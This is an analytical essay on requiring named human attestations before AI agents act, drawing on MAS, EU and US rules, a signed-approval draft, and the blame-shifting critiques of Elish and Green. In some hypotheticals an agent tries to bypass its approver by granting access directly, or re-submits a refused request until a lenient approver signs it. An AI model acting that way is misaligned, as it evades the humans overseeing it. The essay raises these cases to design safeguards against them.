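Institutions should meet the first expectations of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), on governance and identifying risks, from 7 October 2027. Those on human oversight follow in a second phase, due by 7 October 2028, according to *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* in the Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

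The guidelines call for accountable people for each AI system, not for each action it takes. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* describes an inventory in which each institution lists its AI systems with their approved uses, training data and accountable humans. A bank would have to record who is accountable for its payment agent, but that entry wouldn't change with each payment or show whether the person had seen any of them.

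MAS's other document, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), covers individual actions. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry-developed framework that MAS published with financial institutions and technology firms on 3 July. Fintech News Singapore reports that it is aimed at agents that start payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications. SAFR sets out how, before such an action goes ahead, an institution can authorise it, trigger a human review and record the decision.

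SAFR doesn't oblige anyone to build one, however. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't predict what MAS will do next. Singapore's banks therefore have a document with regulatory weight that calls for a named person for each system, but SAFR, which deals with individual actions, lacks that weight. The 2027 consultation would be a natural time to combine the two, though MAS hasn't said it will.

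### How oversight differs from attestation

Suppose a logistics company's agent is about to delete a live database, and the company follows the ASD and IMDA advice to have a human approve first. An on-call engineer reads the request and clicks "approve" from an account that six colleagues share. The company has obtained prior human approval, but if the deletion was a mistake, the company may be unable to establish which engineer clicked, whether the request made clear that the database was live, or whether anyone had looked for a backup.

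An attestation would record a name, an exact action and a stated fact. Existing laws and guidance tend to provide these separately. California's rules provide a name and a decision, the EU's biometric logs provide names and a fact those people confirmed, and IMDA's optional justification provides reasons. Some older rules outside AI go further. For example, some tie a customer's payment authentication to an amount and a payee, some link an electronic signature to its signer, and some make company officers certify accounts by name.

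The gap exists partly because oversight duties deal with how a whole system behaves over time. Someone who approves loan refusals one at a time might never notice that an agent refuses one group of applicants more often than another. Somebody has to watch the whole system over months and be able to switch it off. Named attestations alone would therefore not satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, and an organisation with a high-risk agent might reasonably want both attestations and system-wide oversight.

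Another reason is the amount of work involved. IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. A general duty to sign for actions would have the same problem unless lawmakers could define the few actions that warrant a signature. For now, most companies that want named attestations will have to require them through their own policies or contracts.

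In the last column of the table, "yes" means the rule requires a record or notice of who made the particular decision. A rule that only requires appointing someone to oversee a system doesn't get a "yes".

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom does it address? | Must a person decide before the action? | Must that person be identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, general duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Not in general | No |
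| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14(5) | Yes, from December 2027 | Providers and deployers of remote biometric identification | Yes, two people confirm the match, with exemptions | Yes, in the logs |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(10) | Yes, from December 2027 | Police searching recordings for a suspect | Not always, since the request may follow within 48 hours | Only the authority |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Organisations making significant decisions about individuals | Yes, unless an exception applies | No |
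| California's SB 1120 and the code it amended | Yes | Health plans and health insurers | Yes, to refuse, delay or change care as medically unnecessary | Yes, health plans must name the clinician to the requesting doctor |
| 2024 US statements on nuclear use | As policy only | The US government, and China in the joint statement | Yes | By office, in the US |
| ASD and partners' guidance | No | Organisations that build, supply or use agents | Recommended for high-impact actions | No |
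| NIST draft on agent identity | No | Nobody yet, as it only asks questions | No | No |
| IMDA framework, version 1.5 | No | Organisations deploying agents | Recommended for high-stakes or irreversible actions | No |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | As supervisory expectations, in phases from October 2027 | All financial institutions in Singapore | Human oversight in proportion to risk | Only per system, in the inventory |
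| SAFR | No | Financial institutions that choose to use it | Proposed where an action triggers review | No duty |

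## What must an attestation name?

An attestation should name the signer and the capacity in which they sign, the agent that proposed the action, the exact action, the rule that required a signature, the facts the signer vouches for, the time limits, and what the signature means. If any of these is missing, someone may be able to misuse the attestation, or an investigator may be unable to tell what happened. Two legal rules and one proposed data format together cover most of this list, but none of them covers which facts the signer checked.

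### The person, their capacity and the agent

A name is only useful if it identifies one person. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires this of electronic signatures on the records it regulates. Under *General requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, each signature must be unique to one individual, and nobody else may reuse it or take it over. If a new accounts manager inherited her predecessor's signature, she would appear to have approved last year's payments.

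A shared account is even worse. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an AI assistant that uses an administrator's account to give an employee access to a dashboard. The change looks legitimate because it came from an administrator's account, but the log doesn't show who asked for the access or whether anyone approved it.

The capacity matters when one person holds several roles. Suppose Jordan Chen, the controller in Schrock's wire example, is also a director of the company receiving the money. Unless Chen states a capacity, it may be unclear which company consented. Capacity also limits what a person can authorize. Under Schrock's draft, a deputy can use only powers that the delegation grants and that the absent person holds. A deputy for a treasurer with a $1 million limit therefore couldn't release $2.4 million.

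If the attestation doesn't identify the agent, the gate can't check that the proposer and the approver are different, and a company that discovers a bad payment will struggle to find the same agent's other proposals. The agent's name alone may not be enough, because "agent-recon-7" could run on one model in June and another in July.

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign a fingerprint of the operator's instructions and a commitment to the model's state. Those details could help explain why an agent misbehaved. But the format authorises a range of activity in advance, so it is closer to a standing mandate than to an attestation for one action.

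### The exact action and the rule behind it

Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee approving an agent's order for replacement machinery after seeing the supplier, the quantity and a maximum price. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the shipping destination. An approval of "the machinery order" would seem to cover both versions, but if the attestation lists the order's details, the gate can detect that the employee never agreed to the second version.

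An attestation must name its target with an identifier that refers to only one thing in the system carrying out the action. A company may have two databases called "customers", one live and one for testing, and a person who approves deleting "customers" may be thinking of the wrong one. In the dashboard example, if two dashboards match the employee's request, the software asks her to choose one. From then on, it uses the system's own identifier for the dashboard, which stays accurate if someone renames it.

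The attester can explicitly leave some details open. For example, an approval for "up to $50,000" lets the price fall without a new signature. Gervais recommends that the system reject any changed request unless the original approval explicitly allowed the change. Otherwise the agent decides which changes are too small to mention.

The attestation should also name the rule that required it, including the version. If a company used to require two approvers for a large wire transfer and now requires one, someone investigating an old transfer needs to know which rule applied at the time. Schrock's format includes a fingerprint of the exact policy, so a signature given under version 12 doesn't satisfy version 13, even if the policy's name hasn't changed.

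In the revision of 16 August, Schrock also requires a check against the current policy just before the action. If the policy has changed since the signature, the system refuses the action. This prevents an old approval from bypassing a new restriction, but a correction to an unrelated line of the policy could also void every pending approval.

### The facts, the time limits and the meaning

If an attestation doesn't list the facts it covers, Chen and the purchasing department can each say that the other was supposed to check the supplier's account. The attestation should also name the source of each fact, because two approvers may both confirm an account from the same supplier record, and their two signatures would then reflect only one check.

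The time of signing shows whether the checks were done before the approval and whether the signer still held the relevant role. An expiry time prevents an agent from using a forgotten approval a month later, when the supplier may have changed banks. Tsipursky argues that a narrow permission lasting five minutes is easier to audit than one that stays with an employee all afternoon. An approval for a single action also has to work only once, or an agent that retries a payment could send it twice.

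The last item is what the signature means. eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, which sets out rule 21 CFR 11.50, gives review, approval, responsibility and authorship as examples. For an agent's action, three meanings are worth separating:

- **Authorised:** the signer decided that the action should go ahead.
- **Reviewed:** the signer read the request, but somebody else decides.
- **Personally checked:** the signer established a stated fact themselves.

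One person can do all three. But if two people sign a wire transfer without saying what their signatures mean, each may believe the other checked the account.

### Three models compared

The FDA rule is the simplest of the three models. A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature. These details must also appear on any display or printout, so someone reading a paper copy can see who signed and what the signature means.

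The rule was written for records, such as those a drug manufacturer keeps, not for commands to software. Section 11.50 therefore has no expiry or single-use requirement, and it doesn't specify which details of an action to record. A separate section, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2024), covers linking a signature to its record.

Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018) is narrower but much stricter about the action. When a bank or other payment provider must verify a customer making a remote electronic payment, it must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The resulting authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. Under Article 4, the provider may accept the code only once. The regulation leaves the technology open, and a recital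 mentions both one-time passwords and digital signatures (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018).

Article 5 has two gaps for a company's payment agent. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the listed payees. Moving $10,000 from one listed payee to another changes neither, so a code tied only to those two things would still match. Some payment agents would also fall outside the rule entirely, because providers may skip the procedure for companies that use dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure.

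Schrock's July 2026 draft covers the most. The approver signs a fingerprint of the whole action, along with the policy, the agent and the time limits. The draft is one company's work in progress, not an adopted standard. Schrock later changed its intended status from "Informational" to "Standards Track", but this only shows what the author hopes it will become.

| What the attestation names | 21 CFR 11.50 | Article 5 | Schrock's July draft |
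|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Printed name | The payer, through their login details | An identifier in the organisation's directory |
| Capacity | Not separately | No | Through roles in the directory |
| Agent | No | No | Yes |
| Action | Whatever the signed record contains | Amount and payee | Every detail in the action's description |
| Rule and version | No | No | Yes |
| Facts checked, with sources | No | No | No |
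| Time of signing | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Expiry | No | Not specified | Yes |
| Single use | No | Yes, under Article 4 | Yes |
| Meaning of the signature | Yes | Always agreement to pay | Approved or denied |

### How the fingerprint works

The fingerprint is a hash, a fixed-length number that a standard calculation produces from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write two texts with the same hash under the method that Schrock uses, SHA-256. In the wire example, the process has four steps:

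1. The approval software describes the action in a fixed layout. The description gives the operation (releasing a wire), the treasury system, the wire's number (8841), the amount of $2,400,000.00, the beneficiary's account, the agent, the policy and the time of the proposal.
2. The software calculates the hash of that description.
3. For each of the two approvers, it writes a second text containing this hash, the hash of the policy, the approver's identifier, the number of approvals required, a long random number, and the issue and expiry times.
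4. It calculates the hash of the second text, and the approver's device signs the result.

The layout is fixed because two programs might otherwise list the same payment's details in different orders and get different hashes. Before releasing the money, the gate recalculates the hash from the wire it is about to send, compares it with the hash in the signed text, and checks both signatures. The approvers read a description in ordinary language instead of comparing hashes themselves. The signing software must produce that description from the same text it hashed. These checks don't establish that the approvers actually saw the description.

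### Three ways the approval can fail

Suppose that Chen and the second approver sign for an account ending in 4471, and someone then changes the account to one ending in 4481. The hash of the changed description no longer matches the hash in the signed texts, so the gate blocks the action. An attacker could insert the new hash into those texts, but this would change the texts' own hashes and invalidate the signatures.

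The European rule requires the same result but allows more ways to achieve it. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows a code calculated from only a meaningful part of the account number, or from none of it, as long as the provider still meets every requirement of Article 5(1). The question came up because some customers' security devices accept only digits, whereas international account numbers often contain letters. If a digit left out of the calculation changes, the code stays the same, so the provider has to detect the change another way.

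A full fingerprint can also be too strict. Writing the amount as "2400000.0" instead of "2400000.00" doesn't change the payment, but it does change the hash, so the gate would block a valid wire. And if the account was already wrong when Chen signed, a wire to that account would still pass the hash check.

The approvals also have a time limit. The system issues both requests at 17:21:05, and they expire at 17:36:05. If the second approver signs at 17:37, the wire has only one valid approval and can't go ahead. If both sign by 17:30 but the treasury system doesn't act until 17:40, it must still refuse the wire. The company then has to start again with a new random number, so Chen's earlier signature can't be reused.

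The example uses a fifteen-minute window, but the draft lets each policy set its own. A short window limits how far the facts can change after somebody checks them, but it also pressures the person checking. If the supplier's finance office takes an hour to return a call, a fifteen-minute window encourages Chen to sign without waiting. To keep the approval short-lived without rushing the check, a company could have Chen make the call before the window opens and record when it took place.

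An expiry time also depends on whose clock the system uses. A thief who gets Chen's signing key can sign today and write in last month's date. Schrock acknowledges in the August revision that a signature with the signer's own timestamp can't rule this out. Proving when a signature was made requires independent evidence, such as a timestamp from an outside service. Before an action, the system should check the window against its own clock.

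Finally, suppose the agent presents the approval twice. The treasury system marks the request's random number as used when it releases the wire at 17:25:02. When the same approval arrives again at 17:26, the system finds the number in its records and refuses the approval, even though the details are correct and ten minutes remain.

Single use works only if everyone who could release the wire consults the same records. The July draft promised single use "globally", but a revision Schrock dated 19 July limited the promise to systems that share one up-to-date record of used approvals. Two payment systems with separate records could each accept the approval once and send a total of $4.8 million. Schrock explains that by August the signed text also had to name the system meant to receive it, so a second system should detect that the approval isn't addressed to it.

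Another August addition stops people from combining approvals from different attempts. If two attempts at the same wire transfer each get one signature, an attacker might present the two signatures as a pair. Each attempt now has its own number, which appears in every text signed for that attempt, so signatures from different attempts don't match.

A badly handled refusal can cause a second payment. Suppose the treasury system releases the wire but its reply gets lost. The agent tries again and gets an error, and someone who thinks the wire failed asks Chen to approve a new one. In the access-request design that Biometric Update describes, an identical retry from the same caller returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A payment system could do the same, so that the agent learns the first wire went through.

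### Adding the facts

Chen's signature in Schrock's format doesn't show whether Chen called the supplier, looked at the invoice or did neither. The August revisions didn't add a statement of the facts the approver checked. Schrock notes that a valid set of approvals doesn't prove "current external facts".

A short attestation could fill this gap. The supplier and the checks in this model are invented, while the other details follow Schrock's example:

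> I, Jordan Chen, acting as controller, authorise treasury.example to release wire 8841 once, for $2,400,000.00, to Harlow Castings, account ending 4471. Agent-recon-7 proposed the wire at 17:21:04 UTC on 9 June 2026. The rule is "wires over 100k", version 12, which requires two approvers. This attestation expires at 17:36:05 UTC. I personally checked that the account belongs to Harlow Castings. At 17:22, I called the number in our signed contract, and their finance manager read the account number to me. I relied on the warehouse's receipt of 8 June as evidence that the goods were delivered. I did not check whether we have already paid this invoice. Signed at 17:24:40 UTC.

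The model separates what Chen did from what Chen accepted from someone else. If the goods never arrived, an investigator would start with the warehouse. If the account was wrong, they would look at the phone call and where the number came from.

The sentence about what Chen did not check is at least as useful, because a reader might otherwise assume that a controller's signature covers duplicate invoices. It also lets the second approver see what still needs checking, and the gate can hold the wire until somebody has checked it. For the gate to do this, the software should store each fact in separate fields for the claim, the source, the time and whether the signer checked it personally. The gate could then refuse a large wire to a new account if nobody had vouched for the account, though it still couldn't verify that Chen made the call.

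The list of facts should be short. Every extra line takes time, and an attester who has to confirm fifteen things will soon start confirming them without checking. A company could limit the list to facts that the attester can check and that would make the action wrong if they were false. The agent shouldn't fill in the answers. If the form arrives with "I called the supplier" already written, an attester who signs it is vouching for the agent's guess.

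Adding these facts to Schrock's format should need no new cryptography, because the approver's signature covers every field in the signed text. But other companies' software might not recognise the new fields, so the parties would need to agree on them first.

### Why refusals belong in the record

A signed refusal in Schrock's scheme ends only that attempt, so an agent could propose the same wire transfer again as a new request, perhaps to a different approver. If the company keeps a record of the refusal, the next approver can see that Chen turned the payment down an hour ago. Without that record, an agent that keeps asking will eventually reach an approver who is too rushed to review the request carefully.

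A refusal is more useful with a reason. "The supplier says this isn't their account" should stop every later attempt, whereas "I don't have authority for this" should send the request to someone else. Tsipursky recommends giving employees a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision on. The record should show which of these the employee chose, and should distinguish a refusal from a request that expired because nobody answered.

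An organisation that keeps only approvals also can't calculate the override rate that IMDA recommends tracking.

The record should also include actions that the software refused. In the dashboard example, the employee mentions that the dashboard's owner is away, and the agent tries to grant the employee access directly. The application blocks the attempt and records it in a log that the agent can't edit, linked to the employee's original request. An investigator can then see that the agent tried to bypass the approver, which a list of completed actions wouldn't show.

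### What the records cost in privacy

A detailed attestation can reveal a lot about people who never agreed to appear in it. The model attestation above shows who supplies the company, how much it pays and who answered the phone. An attestation for a medical payment or a dismissal could be far more sensitive. Schrock designed the receipts so that outsiders can keep and check their own copies for years. Once copies have spread, the company can't be sure of deleting them all.

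An explanation in the agent's own words is particularly risky. Schrock warns that one written in the middle of a task may contain details about the other party, internal findings or fragments of the agent's instructions. The draft limits the explanation to 280 characters and recommends a standard reason and a rule number instead where these are enough.

Schrock's format can also replace a sensitive detail with a hash, as it does for the beneficiary's account number in the wire example. The software should add random data, called a salt, before hashing, because account numbers are short enough that someone could otherwise hash every possible number and find the match. The treasury system needs the real number and the salt to check the approval, but someone who sees only the receipt can't read the account number.

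A company could treat the facts in an attestation the same way. The signed record would hold a salted hash of Chen's statement, and the company would keep the full statement in its own files. When it no longer needed the details, it could delete the statement and the salt, and the hash would reveal almost nothing. But nobody could then find out what Chen had vouched for, so the company should keep the statement for as long as someone might reasonably dispute the payment.

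Gervais advises keeping only the minimum evidence needed to explain a decision. The record can state that a fingerprint or face check succeeded without storing the scan. Tsipursky recommends that security teams and managers agree on retention periods and access limits before the system goes live. These limits should also protect the attesters, because a file of named signatures and refusals shows minute by minute how each person works. If employees expect a manager to use the file to rank them by speed, they have a reason to sign quickly and leave out the line about what they didn't check.

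## Who should be the person named?

The person named should control what is at stake, know enough to judge the action, be able to see the evidence, have time to review it, be free to refuse, and have had no part in proposing the action. Few people meet all six conditions for any given action, and the nearest employee may meet only one or two.

### Six conditions for an attester

Without authority, the decision half of an attestation is worthless. A simple test is whether the person could have ordered the same action without an agent. A purchasing assistant who couldn't release a $2.4 million wire by hand shouldn't be able to release it by signing an agent's request. IMDA applies the same principle to permissions, saying that as a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

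The person named should be competent to check the factual claims in the attestation. IMDA warns that people who "vibe code", or have an agent write software from plain descriptions, may lack the engineering knowledge to review what it produces. A competent attester should be able to say what a wrong version of the request would look like. For a supplier payment, that might be a changed bank account, and for a database deletion, it might be a table that another program still uses.

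The person named should be able to see the evidence. Without it, even a competent person can only judge whether the request looks plausible, and if they see only the agent's summary, they are vouching for the agent. In the model attestation, Jordan Chen could confirm the supplier's account only by opening the signed contract and calling the number in it.

The company should measure how long it takes to check a request rather than how long it takes to click to approve it. If confirming an account takes twenty minutes and a manager receives forty requests a day, the checks alone would take more than thirteen hours.

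A person with a "deny" button may still not be free to refuse. A manager whose bonus depends on shipping goods on time has a reason to approve the payment that releases them. An engineer will soon stop refusing requests if they always go to a more agreeable colleague afterward. Schrock and IMDA both recommend tracking how often approvers refuse.

Independence from the proposer is harder to define when the proposer is software. Under Schrock's draft, an approver can't be the initiator, which is typically the agent. But if an employee tells the agent to pay a friend's company and then approves the payment, the employee passes this check because the agent is the recorded initiator. The gate should also exclude whoever gave the agent the task. IMDA recommends recording whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user, which would give the gate the information to do this.

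These conditions often conflict. The buyer who requested the goods knows the supplier best but isn't independent, and the finance director has the authority but rarely has the time. A company can sometimes solve this by splitting the attestation, so that the buyer vouches for the delivery and someone in finance decides on the payment. It can also give a less senior person the authority, up to a limit.

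If nobody is suitable, the agent shouldn't take the action. Dayos, an automation company whose IT agent is one of IMDA's case studies, sorts tickets partly by whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 30% of tickets, the agent diagnoses the fault and a qualified engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't work on another 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems.

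### The operator on shift

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows what can go wrong when responsibility falls on whoever is closest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a blocked flow of water shut the reactor down and backup pumps started automatically. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and turned the backup pumps off. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

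Suppose the plant had required the operator on shift to attest, before turning off the pumps, that the reactor had enough water.

| Condition | The operator on shift |
|---|---|
| Authority | Could turn off the pumps, but managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that clogged |
| Competence | Not the main problem in Elish's account |
| Evidence | No instrument directly showed the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the substitute reading was wrong |
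| Time | Had to interpret many alarms at once |
| Freedom to refuse | Doubtful, because the plant's management climate may have discouraged staff from raising concerns |
| Independence | None, because the operators themselves had decided to turn off the pumps |

The operator could have honestly signed a statement that was false, so the signature would have put a name on record without making the accident less likely. A company creates much the same problem if its agent runs overnight and the gate sends each request to whichever engineer is on call.

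### Requiring two or more approvers

Separation of duties directly addresses only one of the six conditions, independence. Requiring several approvers extends this separation. In Schrock's scheme, a policy can require a set number of different approvers from a larger group, such as two out of five.

Separation of duties reliably stops an agent from approving its own request. Schrock acknowledges that it doesn't stop approvers from colluding, a person from signing under threat, or one person from using several enrolled identities. The signatures give investigators names, which makes insider fraud riskier, but they help little against coercion because the record would name the victim.

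Schrock reports a machine-checked model in which no human can fill two approver slots, but the model doesn't cover the directory that links keys to people. If Chen is enrolled once as a controller and again under a maiden name as a deputy treasurer, the software counts Chen as two people. Whoever enrols approvers has to catch this, for example by checking each enrolment against the payroll.

Two honest approvers can also weaken each other's checks. Let d again be the chance that one approver stops a wrong action. If two approvers check independently, they stop it with probability 1 − (1 − d)². At the 13.6% rate testers achieved in Anthropic's coding study, the pair would stop about 25% of wrong actions. If the second approver trusts the first instead of checking, the figure stays at 13.6%. If each relaxes because the other is there and their individual rates fall to 7%, the pair does no better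 than one careful person. These figures for pairs are illustrative, not measured.

A company can reduce this reliance by hiding the first decision until the second approver has answered, or by giving the two approvers different facts to check. The EU's rule for biometric matches is similar to the first approach, since it requires two people to verify the match separately. The second approach is probably better for a payment. If one approver confirms the bank account and the other confirms the delivery, neither can assume that the other has already made the same check.

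A larger pool of approvers makes it easier to find someone at night, but it also lets more requests go to the most lenient people. If an action needs approval from two of five people and the agent can choose whom to ask, two who approve everything are enough to get any action through. The gate should therefore choose the approvers.

### Can the named actor be something other than a person?

A company can sign a contract, pay damages and lose its licence, so it makes sense to hold it liable for what its agents do. But it relies on its staff to ring a supplier or read an invoice. If an attestation reads only "Harlow Castings' customer confirmed the account", an investigator still has to find out who made the call, and no individual had a personal reason to make it carefully.

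The requirement can name a role, such as "duty treasurer", so that it still works when people take holidays or change jobs. Schrock's draft allows this for its lower grades of assurance, provided that a named human holds the role when the decision is made. The record should give both the role and the person. If it gave only the role, the company would have to reconstruct a rota to learn who decided, and two people covering the same shift could each say the other did.

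The person named should be a human. Even Elish, who is mostly critical of how people assign blame, accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because non-human entities can't answer to society in ways that serve justice. Another AI agent could compare an invoice with a contract faster than Chen could, and a company may have good reasons to use one as a check. The agent's signature can be evidence that the check ran, but a human still has to answer for relying on it.

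The substitution can also happen by accident. A rule that only requires the proposer and approver to differ would let one agent approve another's payment. The same gap appears if a company ties an agent's identity to a supervising agent, as IMDA allows, but doesn't tie the supervising agent to a person. The gate's directory should therefore list only people as approvers, and software should enter its results as evidence in a separate field.

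### What happened when chief executives had to sign

The best-known example of personal certification is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 during a wave of corporate scandals. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. Unlike an agent's proposals, these reports arrive only a few times a year, so the officers have far more time to prepare.

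Section 302, as the U.S. Code (2010) sets it out, covers each annual and quarterly report. The officers certify that:

- they have reviewed the report
- based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission
- based on their knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's finances
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, designed them so that important information reaches them, and evaluated them within the previous 90 days
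- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or others with a significant role in them

The words "based on the officer's knowledge" make it possible to sign honestly, since no finance chief can personally check every sale at every subsidiary. But on its own the qualifier would reward officers for not looking, because they could then truthfully say they knew of nothing wrong. The statements about controls remove much of that incentive because the qualifier doesn't apply to them. An officer who claims not to have heard about a subsidiary's hidden losses has also certified a system meant to report them.

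An attestation for an agent's action needs the same pairing. "To my knowledge, this account belongs to the supplier" is of little use unless the attester also states what they did to find out.

Section 906, a federal criminal provision, requires a separate written statement that the report complies with the securities laws and fairly presents the company's finances. The statement has no knowledge qualifier, but an officer commits a crime only by certifying a report knowing that it falls short. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and twenty years if the officer does so wilfully.

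Another provision, section 304, applies even if neither officer signed a false statement. If a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, the two officers must repay any bonuses, other incentive pay and profits from selling the company's shares that they received in the twelve months after the faulty report. The text doesn't say that the misconduct must be their own.

Congress also took some care in choosing whom to name. The law firm Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) notes that section 302 doesn't apply to lower-level employees who give "subcertifications", the supporting statements that senior officers rely on. A false certification can help show that an officer is unfit to serve and lead to a ban. The heaviest duty therefore falls on the people who can change the controls rather than on the nearest employee.

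It is much less clear whether the signatures made the accounts more accurate. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the whole act. Surveys of informed people suggested that financial reporting had improved, while the direct costs fell disproportionately on smaller companies and declined over time. According to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), the review found that many of the dire consequences critics predicted didn't appear, but that it was hard to show the act had been beneficial overall. Certification was only one of the act's many changes, so even a clear overall benefit wouldn't show that the signatures caused it.

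Studies of certification alone have mostly looked at share prices. Florida State University (2007) describes research by Bruce Haslem, Utpal Bhattacharya and Peter Groznik which found that certification didn't sway investors. Haslem said this was because the market had already sorted good companies from bad. *Stock market reaction to financial statement certification by bank holding company CEOs* found a small effect for 42 banking groups that the US markets regulator required to certify under a separate order in 2002. Their shares gained an average of 0.3% to 0.6% more than expected on the day, mainly because of the groups that certified before the deadline. Neither result is much evidence about accuracy, because investors might ignore a signature that made a finance chief more careful, or welcome one that changed nothing.

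Certification regimes can also become paperwork exercises. In testimony to Congress about the act's audits of internal controls, Cunningham (2025) argued that companies may design controls to be easy to audit instead of effective, and that a company with strong controls can still publish wrong figures. Cunningham was criticizing the audits rather than the officers' signatures, but an attestation form could also end up easy to check instead of effective if a company judges it by whether every field is filled in.

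Naming a person is justified more by the responsibility it creates than by any proven gain in accuracy. Sarbanes-Oxley made it hard for chief executives to deny knowing what was in their companies' accounts, and a well-chosen attester would find it similarly hard to deny knowing about an agent's payment.

### When the signer absorbs the blame

Madeleine Elish objects that the person named can be held responsible when the responsibility belongs elsewhere. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

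One of her examples is close to an attestation. In 2015, Tesla proposed requiring the driver to sign off by clicking the turn signal before the car changed lanes by itself. The company could advertise a car that changed lanes on its own while the driver remained responsible for each change.

Her account of aircraft autopilots shows how a technical standard can produce the same result. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. If a crash then results from how the pilot and the autopilot interacted, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. A gate could have the same flaw if the company counts it as working whenever it obtains a valid signature, because every wrong payment with a valid signature would then be the signer's fault by definition.

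In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would likely not be at fault and didn't rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Video showed the driver looking down before the crash. She may well have shared the blame, but she hadn't designed the system that relied on her to react at the last moment.

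Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer's software rather than to the technicians, who had no way of seeing the fault, and the accidents were investigated for months before they were publicized. This suggests that a signature could make scapegoating easier, because people would have a name to blame before anyone had examined the system.

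Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and how Americans perceived them, so it can't show how often this happens, and she doesn't analyse legal liability. Attesters also have more time than safety drivers and pilots, because the gate can hold a payment while Chen makes a call. Chen loses that advantage if there are sixty requests in the queue.

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules can make a bad system look safe enough to use. Officials can promote an algorithm as better than human judgement and, when critics object, point to the human who checks it. If the system fails, they can blame that human.

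Green's main example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false face-recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the police officers' investigation. So did the police chief, who said that the facial recognition hadn't failed and that a detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did investigate poorly, but they hadn't chosen to use a system with that error rate.

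The same thing could happen with a payment agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gets 100 of every 1,000 payments wrong and attesters stop 13.6% of those. About 86 wrong payments would still go out, each with a valid signature from someone who could be disciplined. Green recommends improving such a system or no longer using it, since adding more overrides doesn't fix the fault.

Green also argues that better oversight wouldn't fully solve the problem, because if reviewers caught every error, it would be harder to argue that an unjust system shouldn't exist at all. This concern applies strongly to predicting who will commit a crime, and much less to paying invoices, where people mostly agree on the aim. Green's evidence that people judge algorithms badly also comes largely from predictions about people, and a bank account's owner is easier to confirm than a defendant's future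 conduct. But Green's argument about shifting blame doesn't depend on those differences.

### Matching responsibility to control

The most convincing reply to Elish and Green is to limit what the attester answers for. Chen should answer for the decision to pay and for the checks Chen claims to have made. Other people controlled the agent, the records and the workload, and Chen's signature shouldn't relieve them of responsibility.

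| What went wrong with the wire | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| Chen never made the call described in the attestation | Chen |
| Chen rang the number in the contract, but a fraudster had altered the file | Whoever is responsible for protecting the contract files |
| The agent keeps treating forged invoices as genuine | The company that deployed it, and the developer if the product is defective |
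| The signing screen showed a different account from the one Chen signed for | The supplier or operator of the signing software |
| Chen had two minutes for a twenty-minute check | The manager who set the workload |

More than one row can apply. If Chen skipped the call and the agent had a known fault, both Chen and the company should answer for the loss.

Someone senior should also sign for the decision to use the agent at all. Green proposes something similar for governments. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The report would then go through public review. A private company could skip the public review but still require its finance director to certify the payment agent's error rate and the results of tests on the people who approve its payments. That certificate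 would resemble the one required by section 302, in which senior officers vouch for the controls.

Companies already divide duties along these lines. In another of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for whether the tool is appropriate and has proper human oversight. A technical team is responsible for its design and monitoring, and subject specialists check the drafts before anyone relies on them. If a specialist misses an error, the specialist has failed to check the draft properly, but the owner still has to explain why the tool produced the error.

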